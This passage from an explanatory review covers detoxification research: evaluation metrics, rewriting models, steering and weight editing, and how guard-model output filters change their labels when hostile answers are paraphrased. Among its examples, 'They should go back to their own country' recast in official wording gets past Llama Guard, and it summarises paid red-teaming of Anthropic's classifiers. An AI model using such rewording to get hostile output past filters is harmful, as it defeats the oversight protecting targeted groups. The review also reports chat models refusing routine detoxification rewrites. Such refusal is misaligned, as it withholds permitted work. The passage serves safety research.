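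In Hebrew, the judge gave the human references a similarity of only 0.580, lower than it gave most of the programs' outputs, although a second annotator had reviewed each reference for meaning. The judge may be less accurate in Hebrew because its training ratings covered only the nine original languages. Some references may also not match the original meaning closely. Measuring how much each problem contributed to the low score would require new human ratings.

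The choice of sentences also limits both rankings. To build the French test set, researchers first asked a language model which comments could be detoxified. On one source, it rejected about half of the highly toxic sentences but only 22% of the less toxic ones. The Japanese annotator reviewed 3,488 sentences to get 600 rewrites, and left out most of the others because the whole text was toxic. The Hebrew team kept only explicitly offensive comments. As with *ParaDetox*, this selection removes many of the texts in which hostile meaning would survive a change of words.

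### How well the measures agree with people

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) checked the automatic measures against the human ratings from 2024, which cover 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites in nine languages. For each language, it calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the rewrites in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

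| Measure | 2024 version | 2025 version | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Classifier's score for the rewrite | Also uses the original and the reference | The 2025 version agreed better with people in eight languages, the 2024 version in English |
| Content | Similarity to the original | 40% similarity to the original, 60% to the reference | The 2024 version had the highest correlation in five languages |
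| Fluency | ChrF | XCOMET | ChrF was near zero in five languages, while XCOMET was positive but weak in German and Hindi |
| Joint score | Product of the three | Product of the three | The 2024 version was the worst in all nine languages |

The 2025 joint score did best in five languages. In the other four, including English, a version without the separate similarity term did slightly better, because XCOMET already compares meanings. These results strongly support changing the measures after 2024, even though the new version gives copying a high score.

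In Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, people's ratings of content followed closeness to the original, although Protasov and colleagues had expected the reference to help. They suggest that raters may have prioritised preserving the original text, and warn that this can penalise good paraphrases. If so, the preference for small edits comes partly from the people whose ratings serve as the standard, and a measure that agrees with them better will also favour small edits.

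Language models were useful judges of toxicity. On six systems set aside for testing, the 2025 classifier measure beat the general-purpose models only in Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language, and a Llama model trained on the ratings agreed with them most closely in five. But a language model is not always the better judge. For content, the 2025 similarity measure beat the general-purpose models in six languages.

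Fluency was the hardest quality to judge. In the 2025 competition's own tests, no general-purpose model's fluency scores reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings, and the organisers kept the automatic fluency score even in the judge's ranking. One likely reason for the low correlation is that the fluency labels varied little, with 11,295 of the 12,279 training pairs (92%) given the same positive label. A model trained on these pairs learned to answer "fluent" every time.

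These results may not carry over to other detoxifiers. Protasov and colleagues repeated the test on an older Russian collection, with 875 sentences and 15 systems. There the classifier measure beat both language models they tried, whereas nearly all the language models had beaten it on the 2024 Russian data. More importantly, the toxicity correlations measure agreement on which of two texts is worse, so a measure could match those ratings perfectly and still never detect a demand that both texts contain.

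Measuring residual toxicity would require showing readers the rewrite and the surrounding conversation, but not the original, and asking whether the rewrite insults, threatens or demeans anyone. Other readers could then check whether the harmless content survived. Separating these judgments would prevent a rewrite that only swaps words from getting credit for preserving the original's hostility.

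### When the classifier overstates toxicity

Most of the errors described so far make detoxifiers look better than they are, but some make them look worse. In 2024 the competition's classifier gave the human references an average non-toxicity score of 0.266 in Chinese and 0.367 in Hindi. People who compared the same references with the originals gave them 0.963 and 0.975. The human comparison was an easier test, but other annotators had already checked the Chinese references for toxicity, so the classifier was probably wrong about many of them. Its low scores brought the automatic J of the Chinese references down to 0.201.

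Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had already reported this kind of disagreement in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which studied models that write new text instead of programs that rewrite comments. Human and automatic scores broadly agreed, but after strong measures to reduce toxicity, people often did not consider the remaining high-scoring texts toxic.

This pattern can appear even if the classifier never changes, because as detoxification removes toxic texts, mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining flags. The invented classifier from the first section catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. When 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, 47% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts in 1,000, the classifier flags 8 of them along with 99 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

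The texts that pass have the opposite problem, since they include any hostility the classifier cannot detect. A team that reviews only flagged rewrites will conclude that its classifier is too strict, but the classifier may seem too lenient to a team that reviews only the rewrites that passed. The same classifier could have both faults, so reviewers should check a random sample from each group.

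## Whether whole-sentence rewriting and changes inside the model do better

Unlike word replacement, rewriting a whole sentence can remove a hostile demand along with the insult. A model trained on cleaner text, or one that has been changed internally, might never write the demand. But each of these methods needs some signal of what counts as toxic. If that signal comes from a classifier that mostly reacts to offensive words, the method can still leave the hostile meaning behind.

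### Rewriting the whole sentence

Yu and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, to rewrite sentences in two stages. In the first, it learned from 2,011 of the human rewrites in *ParaDetox*. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a formula rewards its better attempts. The model wrote four versions of each toxic sentence s, and each version o earned the reward

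R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the version is clean. Sim is the similarity between the two texts' embeddings, and λ sets how much cleanliness counts relative to similarity. Yu and colleagues got the best results with λ = 5. Training then made a version more likely if its reward was above the average of the four, and less likely if it was below. This stage needs toxic sentences but no human rewrites.

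The first stage was needed partly because chat models often refuse this kind of work. Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences without any training, and still refused 99 after reinforcement learning alone.

The reward works better than the joint score J on the voting example. With the invented scores used earlier, "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote" scores 5 × 0.69 + 0.9 = 4.35, while "I think you are mistaken" scores 5 × 0.95 + 0.6 = 5.35. The second version loses 0.3 for similarity, but a difference of 0.06 in the classifier's probability offsets that. If the classifier gives both versions the same probability, however, the version that keeps the demand scores higher, and training teaches the model to keep such demands.

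The classifier is therefore crucial. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on *ParaDetox*, where the toxic and clean versions of a sentence often differ by only a word or two. Such pairs are useful for teaching a classifier about offensive words but poorly suited to teaching it about anything else. When Yu and colleagues raised λ from 5 to 7, the share of clean rewrites fell slightly instead of rising. They suggest that the reward classifier may miss subtle toxicity that the test classifier catches, but the drop was only about five sentences, so it is weak evidence.

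They tested the model on *ParaDetox* and on the data behind DetoxLLM, which it had not seen in training (figures are percentages):

| | *ParaDetox*: non-toxic | Similarity | J | DetoxLLM data: non-toxic | Similarity | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 97.1 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' model | 96.0 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 83.3 | 51.3 |
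| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 46.1 |

The model beats the human references on *ParaDetox* mainly because it stays closer to the original wording. On the DetoxLLM data it has the best J of the three, but the classifier still found toxicity in 29% of its rewrites, compared with 5% for DetoxLLM. Yu and colleagues attribute some of its difficulty with that data to web addresses, usernames and emojis.

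They attribute the model's weakness on implicit toxicity mainly to a lack of implicit examples in the training data. More such examples would probably help, but the reward would also need a classifier that recognises them. Unlike DID, the model would still have no way to decline a text it can't clean faithfully.

### Rewriting the training data

Developers can also rewrite the text used to train a language model. These rewrites do not have to preserve meaning as strictly, because nobody will publish them under the original writer's name.

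Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, nevertheless aim to change each text as little as possible. They had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan board notorious for racist and sexist posts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, just below the 0.14 for conversations Gemini wrote from scratch.

The starting score of 0.19 is surprisingly low for such a board. Many of the messages may be harmless, but some may be hostile in ways that Perspective scores low, and we can't tell the two apart from an average. Jiang and colleagues' main results include no figure for implicit toxicity.

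The researchers also tested whether the cleaned messages were still useful. Gemini extracted facts from the original discussions and turned them into a quiz of 5,000 questions. A smaller model trained on the cleaned messages answered 92% of them correctly, so the rewriting had preserved a lot of information. But people often present stereotypes and conspiracy theories as facts, so a rewriter that tries to preserve facts has to recognise which supposed facts are slanders.

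The computation required is another obstacle. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it, although developers could reuse the cleaned data and use smaller models for some of the rewriting.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, went further and measured what models wrote after training on rewritten text. Their system, HSPD, rewrites posts from DynaHate in three steps:

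1. A prompt asks a language model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite the post.
2. A smaller model, trained on the hateful posts, predicts each next token alongside it. HSPD lowers the scores of the tokens that the hateful model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model.
3. HSPD produces 18 versions with different amounts of randomness, and keeps the one with the best combination of non-toxicity and similarity.

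The strength of the second step varies from token to token. If δ is the distance between the two models' predictions, the strength is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

which is 0 when the predictions agree and approaches 1 as they move apart. It determines both how many tokens HSPD penalises and how heavily.

Shao and colleagues trained several existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts, then had each model continue statements from ToxiGen 25 times. They scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data. At first, GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. After training, it did so for 18%. For statements about disability, a subject they had left out of the training posts, the figure fell from 40% to 19%. (The starting figure of 0.42 in the paper's abstract belongs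 to rival methods, not to the untouched model.)

They also counted "toxic" word stems in GPT2-XL's output. The count fell from 37.86 to 22.55 per thousand tokens on the four familiar subjects, and from 27.61 to 19.20 on disability. Some of the fall could come from ordinary words, because the stems are the 50 that stood out most in the original posts on a measure of word frequency. The list contains slurs and swear words, but also "just", "think", "good" and "love". The words that vanished completely from the rewritten posts also include both misspelled insults and ordinary words such as "waterfall" and "pillow".

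The published rewrites contain errors that such a count misses. One post used a slur to claim that Jews were in charge. HSPD changed it to "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. It changed a wish to stab a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly", and an obscene complaint about foreigners into "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the writer's opinion. HSPD was free to rewrite the whole sentence, but it made the same errors as the word-replacement programs.

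The second step may be part of the reason, since it penalises individual tokens. In a simplified version of the GPT2-XL test, rewriting by prompt alone lowered the toxicity figure only from 54% to 48%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 26%. With Llama-2, however, texts rewritten by prompt alone lowered the figure from 59% to 25%.

Most ToxiGen statements contain no profanity, so this was partly a test of how models respond to implicit toxicity. But Shao and colleagues give no separate result for implicit statements, and they measured toxicity only with Detoxify, which had also helped to choose the training texts. After the training, Llama-2 continued a hostile statement about trans women with "it's a common belief that there are no 'good women'". A person would call that toxic, but it contains no offensive word. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no systematic human evaluation.

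### Steering a model as it writes

A model that writes its own answer doesn't have to preserve another author's meaning, so if it starts to write "Foreigners out", it can write something else. Steering methods take advantage of this by changing the model's calculations while it produces text.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and it is possible to read a prediction for the next token from any layer, not just the last. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use these early predictions to find tokens to avoid. They look for three layers:

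- **The toxic layer (T)**, where the model's internal numbers differ most between safe and unsafe answers.
- **The safety layer (S)**, whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- **The hallucination layer (H)**, whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer, E.

If q is the probability that a layer gives to a token x, DSCD combines the three and compares the result with the final layer:

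q_B(x) = q_H(x) − q_S(x) + q_T(x)

score(x) = log(q_E(x) / q_B(x))

A token therefore scores badly if the toxic layer gives it a high probability and the safety layer doesn't. To avoid nonsense, DSCD excludes tokens that the final layer gives less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely token.

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on harmful requests that people had disguised to get past a model's safety training. A RoBERTa classifier judged whether the answers were safe. They then had GPT-4o judge answers too, because they had concluded that RoBERTa could only detect whether "certain tokens from the training corpus appear in the output". These are the average shares of safe answers:

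| Model | Judge | Without DSCD | With DSCD | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RoBERTa | 57.5% | 65.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | RoBERTa | 42.1% | 57.9% | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.6% | 4.9 |

About two thirds of the gain disappeared with the better judge. The rest could be chance, because GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with samples of only 35 or 49 answers for each kind of request. The result suggests that more researchers should check their own classifier this way, since few do.

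DSCD's clearest success was in steering models away from a single swear word. They became much less likely to write "s***" when given a sentence that was about to end in it. Neither that test nor the harmful requests measure implicit toxicity, such as the claim that women can't be trusted with money. A model can still write that claim even if it refuses to explain how to hack a cash machine.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, did use implicit material. Their method changes attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand. Wang and colleagues choose a few dozen by estimating the probability that a head's activity is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity:

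PNS = P(toxic with the activity, and not toxic without it)

Nobody can observe the same sentence both with and without the activity, so they calculate a lower bound on this probability from the data. They do not claim to have identified the model's true causal structure. For each chosen head, they then find the average difference v between its activity on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. While the model writes, they shift the head's activity z in the non-toxic direction:

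z ← z + α · σ · v

Here σ reflects how much the head's activity normally varies, and α sets the strength of the push.

The method needs pairs of sentences that differ only in toxicity. Wang and colleagues built ParaTox by having the language model Vicuna-13B write a toxic and a non-toxic version of statements from the ToxiGen and Implicit Hate datasets. They removed versions that were blank, irrelevant or nonsensical and counted every non-toxic version as valid. This check would not catch a polite version that kept the stereotype. If many of these remain, v will partly measure the difference between rude and polite wording.

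The results show a trade-off between toxicity and fluency. The table gives figures for LLaMA-3-8B. Detoxify scored toxicity, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a large rise usually means the text has become unnatural.

| Test sentences | Heads changed | α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
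| *ParaDetox* | 0 | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| *ParaDetox* | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| *ParaDetox* | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| *ParaDetox* | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Implicit Hate | 0 | – | 0.299 | 16.4 | 1.40 |
| Implicit Hate | 36 | 5 | 0.214 | 17.0 | 1.28 |
| Implicit Hate | 72 | 5 | 0.145 | 17.2 | 1.22 |
| Implicit Hate | 72 | 10 | 0.099 | 78.0 | 0.31 |

A moderate push lowers toxicity at a small cost in fluency. A strong one nearly eliminates toxicity on *ParaDetox*, but it also ruins the text. (When discussing *ParaDetox*, Wang and colleagues quote a fall from 0.2630 to 0.1451 as the number of heads rises from 18 to 72. Those figures are for Implicit Hate. On *ParaDetox* the fall was from 0.3858 to 0.3230.)

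Even the moderate setting of 36 heads and α = 5 lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 51.4% to 46.7%, and steering roughly doubled the time per answer. On the larger Vicuna-13B, the best of four settings lowered the toxicity score only from 0.213 to 0.204, and one setting raised it.

Steering can change what a model claims as well as how it words the claim, whereas a rewriter that preserves meaning can change only the wording. In one example, a model had to continue a statement that women should submit to their husbands. It called this their "natural role" without steering, but "an outdated notion" with it.

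In Wang and colleagues' study, two of the paper's authors also judged 60 outputs from each version of LLaMA-3-8B, 20 from each of the three datasets, without knowing which method had produced which output. They were told to count mild or implicit toxicity, such as a polite sentence about wives obeying their husbands. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, or about three fewer toxic outputs in 60. The raters agreed on 87% of the toxicity ratings, but with so few toxic outputs, they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance. The study doesn't give separate human ratings for the implicit datasets, and Wang and colleagues warn that subtler harms may persist.

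### Editing the weights

Steering must be applied whenever the model runs, while knowledge editing permanently changes a small part of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The best-known version for detoxification, DINM, finds the layer where safe and unsafe answers to a harmful request differ most, then adjusts that layer until the model is more likely to give the safe answer.

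The DSCD tests included Llama-2-7B-chat edited with DINM. RoBERTa classified 95.2% of the edited model's answers as safe, but GPT-4o classified only 61.3% as safe.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, gives another reason to distrust high safety scores. Some edited models answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." The classifier counted these answers as safe, which is correct only in the narrow sense that they neither help with the harmful request nor insult anyone. Dong and colleagues call this problem pseudo-detoxification. With strong DINM edits, three of the six models tested produced almost nothing but repetition on 50 harmful requests. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

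Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and between 1 and 15 editing steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition, while the weakest edits left many unsafe answers. In CausalDetox, the strongest steering brought LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity close to zero, but its fluency rating was only 0.45 out of 2, so the low toxicity may be partly the same effect. Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, and any test of detoxification could do the same. Their detector catches only extreme repetition, so it would miss other kinds of nonsense.

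Even with this stricter count and carefully chosen settings, the edits often failed in two situations:

- **Several edits in a row:** Dong and colleagues edited each model to refuse ten harmful requests, one after another. Failures fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. In Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit.
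- **Other languages:** They tested edits in nine languages. Only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently, and other models did especially badly in Bengali and Hindi. For most models, an edit made in English did little to protect against the same request in another language.

A platform would need to remove far more than ten kinds of hostile claim, in many languages. Stereotypes would probably be harder to edit out than answers to harmful requests, because there is no single safe answer to steer the model towards. The study did not test this.

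### Which methods have evidence on implicit toxicity

| Method | Implicit material in the test | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning detoxifier | No separate test | Classifier |
| Generative Data Refinement | No separate test | Perspective |
| HSPD | ToxiGen statements, mostly without profanity | Detoxify |
| DSCD | None; mainly harmful requests | RoBERTa and GPT-4o |
| CausalDetox | ToxiGen and Implicit Hate | Detoxify, plus two of the researchers for a small sample |
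| Knowledge editing | None; harmful requests | Gemini 2.0 Flash and a repetition detector |

Only CausalDetox has evidence from human evaluation that covers implicit toxicity, and that evidence is a few outputs in a sample of 60. HSPD has indirect evidence, since its models responded to mostly implicit statements with text that Detoxify scored as less toxic. Its examples show hostile claims surviving in the training data, so the lower scores may partly reflect politer wording. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning detoxifier mostly concerns explicit toxicity, and its developers say it handles implicit toxicity badly. The results for Generative Data Refinement do not separate the two kinds. DSCD has good evidence on one swear word and weak evidence on harmful requests. The knowledge-editing study shows that a model can easily appear less toxic because the edit has broken it.

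Changing the model has one advantage over rewriting people's texts, because the model can drop a hostile claim without misrepresenting anyone. Measuring that advantage would require people to separately rate the hostility and the fluency of what a steered or edited model writes in response to implicit statements. Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how the same methods would work on the largest current models.

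## How output filters respond when the same content is reworded

Even a model trained or steered away from toxicity can write something hostile, so many developers also run an output filter on its answers. The filter only has to label each answer correctly, not rewrite it, and its label should stay the same however the model phrases the answer.

### How a guard model labels an answer

A guard model takes the developer's policy, the user's prompt and the model's answer as one text, then predicts the next token. Meta trained Llama Guard to continue with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "safe" can serve as a score. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, write this score as p = G(a), where a is the answer and p lies between 0 and 1. An answer counts as safe if p is at least 0.5. Higher scores are better here, unlike in earlier sections, where they meant more toxicity.

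If a₁, …, aₙ are paraphrases of an answer a₀, the guard should satisfy

label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every i

Guards can lack semantic consistency, meaning that they score text differently when it is reworded, even when the text is simple. In one example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both sentences decline a request, but the guard labelled the second one unsafe, perhaps because it contains the word "unsafe".

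A guard that calls every text safe is perfectly consistent but catches no toxic text, so consistency alone doesn't make a guard accurate. The consistency requirement also applies only to texts that mean the same thing, and meaning can depend on the prompt. For example, "That's a great point" is harmless as a reply to a remark about gardening but hostile as a reply to a racist one.

### The filters that companies run

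Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Reading the answer without the prompt turned out to be a weakness, because a prompt can give ordinary words a special meaning that the answer alone doesn't reveal. The newer classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore read the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing.

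The production version works in two stages. First, a probe checks every exchange by applying a simple formula to numbers the model already calculates. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to trigger it. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

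Anthropic also paid people to try to defeat each version. In the table below, a serious failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious failures | Attempts | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Checked together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
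| Checked together in two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but there are too few failures to rank the three newer systems. One failure in 198,000 attempts could occur even if the true failure rate were as high as the oldest system's. Combined, the three newer systems failed eight times in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is firmer evidence of a lower failure rate, but the comparison is rough because the questions and payments changed between rounds.

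The refusal rate is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the refused queries may have deserved refusal. The table doesn't include a false negative rate for everyday traffic. To measure one, people would have to label a large sample of the exchanges that the filter passed.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. A classifier that needs little compute first checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject such as biology, and one that needs more compute then examines the conversations that do. OpenAI also says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time, and that other systems look for patterns across several conversations.

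Such filters can affect how often a model refuses risky requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused one risky biology task, while every version with the full production safeguards refused it. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

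The companies consider the problem unsolved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The passage gives no error rates.

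Anthropic's figures cover questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not toxicity. For toxicity, the best evidence on rewording comes from open guard models, which anyone can download and test.

### Label flips in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The same model paraphrased each answer and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. Six guard models then scored the answers and the remaining paraphrases.

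The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for answers that the guard had first scored as clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or clearly safe (0.75 and above). The figures are percentages:

| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Ambiguous | Clearly safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
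| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Half of the answers that Llama Guard 8B scored as clearly unsafe had a paraphrase that it classified as safe, while only one in 400 of the clearly safe answers had a paraphrase that it classified as unsafe. All six guards show this lopsided pattern, so rewording seems much more likely to get hostile content through than to get harmless content blocked.

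An output filter can rate much the same demand as far less hostile when it is reworded in official language. In one published pair of sentences, Llama Guard 8B gave 0.02 to "They should go back to their own country" and 0.50 to "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions", where a higher score means less hostile.

The 50% figure doesn't mean that a paraphrase has an even chance of getting through. If each of n paraphrases flips the label with probability q, independently of the others, then

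label flip rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the filter's verdict, about 54% of sets with 15 paraphrases will contain at least one that does. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote some paraphrase sets by hand, with 15 to 18 versions each. If the automatic sets are about as large, a chance of only about 4.5% per paraphrase is enough for half the sets to contain a changed verdict.

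Real paraphrases are not independent, which widens the range of possible flip rates for individual paraphrases. If half of the sets of 15 contain at least one flip, the share of all paraphrases that flip could be as low as 3.3%, with one flip in each of those sets, or as high as 50%, with every paraphrase in them flipping. This share is more relevant to everyday use, because an ordinary answer reaches the filter in only one wording. The share of sets with at least one flip matters more when someone can keep trying.

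Flips in the handwritten sets can be rare but large. Llama Guard 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976 across many prompts, close to the 0.999 it gave a standard refusal. But after at least one prompt, the two sentences' scores differed by 0.988, almost the whole scale.

Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of answers in each group, but it can be partly estimated from the percentages. When they divided the answers at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of those that Llama Guard 8B had labelled unsafe flipped. The smallest group that fits is 22 answers, with 13 flips, though 26 out of 44 would also fit. With only 22 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The safe groups must be much larger. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 clearly safe answers, because one flip among fewer would give a higher percentage.

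Some flips may also correct the guard's mistakes, because the guard's own score, rather than a person's judgment, determined which original answers counted as unsafe. Some paraphrases changed the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", scored 0.90, but the second could come from a computer security manual.

Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen, their paraphrase filter, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the threshold used in the experiment, Qwen accepted 301 pairs as equivalent, but people had rated 108 of those (36%) too low to count as equivalent. The experiment itself may contain fewer bad paraphrases, because deliberate paraphrases are probably closer in meaning than the test pairs. Requiring a confidence of at least 95% lowered the error rate to 17% but rejected more than 85% of the true paraphrases.

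The division into three groups causes a further difficulty, which a technique called temperature scaling exposes. The technique makes an overconfident guard less extreme by dividing its log-odds by a constant T:

p_T = σ(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability. With T = 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, which moves the answer from clearly unsafe to ambiguous. No label changes, because no score crosses 0.5. Yet ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate for ambiguous answers fell from 50% to about 3%, and the average over all guards and groups fell from 36% to 21%, only because answers had moved between groups. Comparisons between guards should therefore use flip rates split at the actual threshold.

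### Training a guard to be consistent

Paraphrase sets can also serve as training material. For each set, Pinneri and Louizos choose a target score p̂ and adjust the guard to reduce

L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

which is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score. The method needs no human labels and changes only a small add-on to the guard's weights, so one graphics card is enough.

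Using the average score as the target reduced flips but also raised scores, so the guards became consistent partly by labeling more texts safe, and their accuracy fell slightly. Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a rule based on how the scores are spread. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

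Suppose a guard gives five versions of a hostile demand safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90 (all scores here are invented). The target is 0.10, so training lowers the scores of the two polite versions that got through. If five versions of a stereotype score 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, however, the target is 0.92, and training trains the guard to pass the one version it had caught. The method works only if the guard already classifies most wordings correctly, which is least likely for implicit toxicity.

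The next table shows flip rates at the actual threshold before and after training, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Flips among answers labelled unsafe | Flips among answers labelled safe | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 8B | 59.09 → 50.00 | 0.54 → 1.59 | 72.49 → 74.54 |
| Llama Guard 1B | 79.49 → 36.78 | 1.29 → 2.90 | 68.72 → 72.03 |
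| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.66 → 65.35 | 1.48 → 2.33 | 80.77 → 82.89 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.44 → 46.84 | 4.28 → 3.63 | 79.94 → 79.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38 → 35.71 | 1.09 → 1.78 | 47.73 → 49.06 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64 → 33.80 | 0.84 → 3.56 | 47.96 → 49.12 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced variability by about 58%, measured by the fall in the average of the three-group rates. At the actual threshold, the average flip rate for answers labelled unsafe fell by about a third, from 68% to 45%. The flip rate for answers labelled safe rose in five of the six guards.

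A lower flip rate need not mean fewer flips, either. The smallest counts that fit Llama Guard 1B's figures are 31 flips among 39 unsafe answers before training and 32 among 87 afterwards. If those are the real counts, training lowered the rate by making the guard label more answers unsafe, and hardly changed the number of flips. That could still be an improvement. Before training, Llama Guard 8B gave similar scores to a sentence claiming that women avoid computer science because it is hard (0.94) and to its paraphrase (0.90), but it was wrong about both. After training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40.

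Accuracy improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest flip rate for unsafe answers but still mislabelled about half of the BeaverTails dataset.

Pinneri and Louizos then tested the guards on styles that the training had not included: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Most of the rates fell, but four rose:

| Guard model | Group | Before | After |
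| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 8B | Clearly safe | 6.47% | 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 1B | Clearly safe | 13.26% | 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Ambiguous | 68.94% | 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Clearly safe | 18.90% | 26.85% |

In three of the four, the guard blocked a harmless answer in at least one unusual style. Such errors were far more common here than with ordinary paraphrases even before training, so an unusual style can make a guard too strict as well as too lenient.

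### Changes of style, checked by people

Pinneri and Louizos had no human labels for their paraphrases. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) collected some for a smaller test of four guard models in *Know Thy Judge*. They call the models judges because researchers also use them to score safety experiments. They took 100 answers to harmful requests, 50 of which a majority of three people had labelled unsafe. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the originals for 99% of the news versions and all of the lists and stories.

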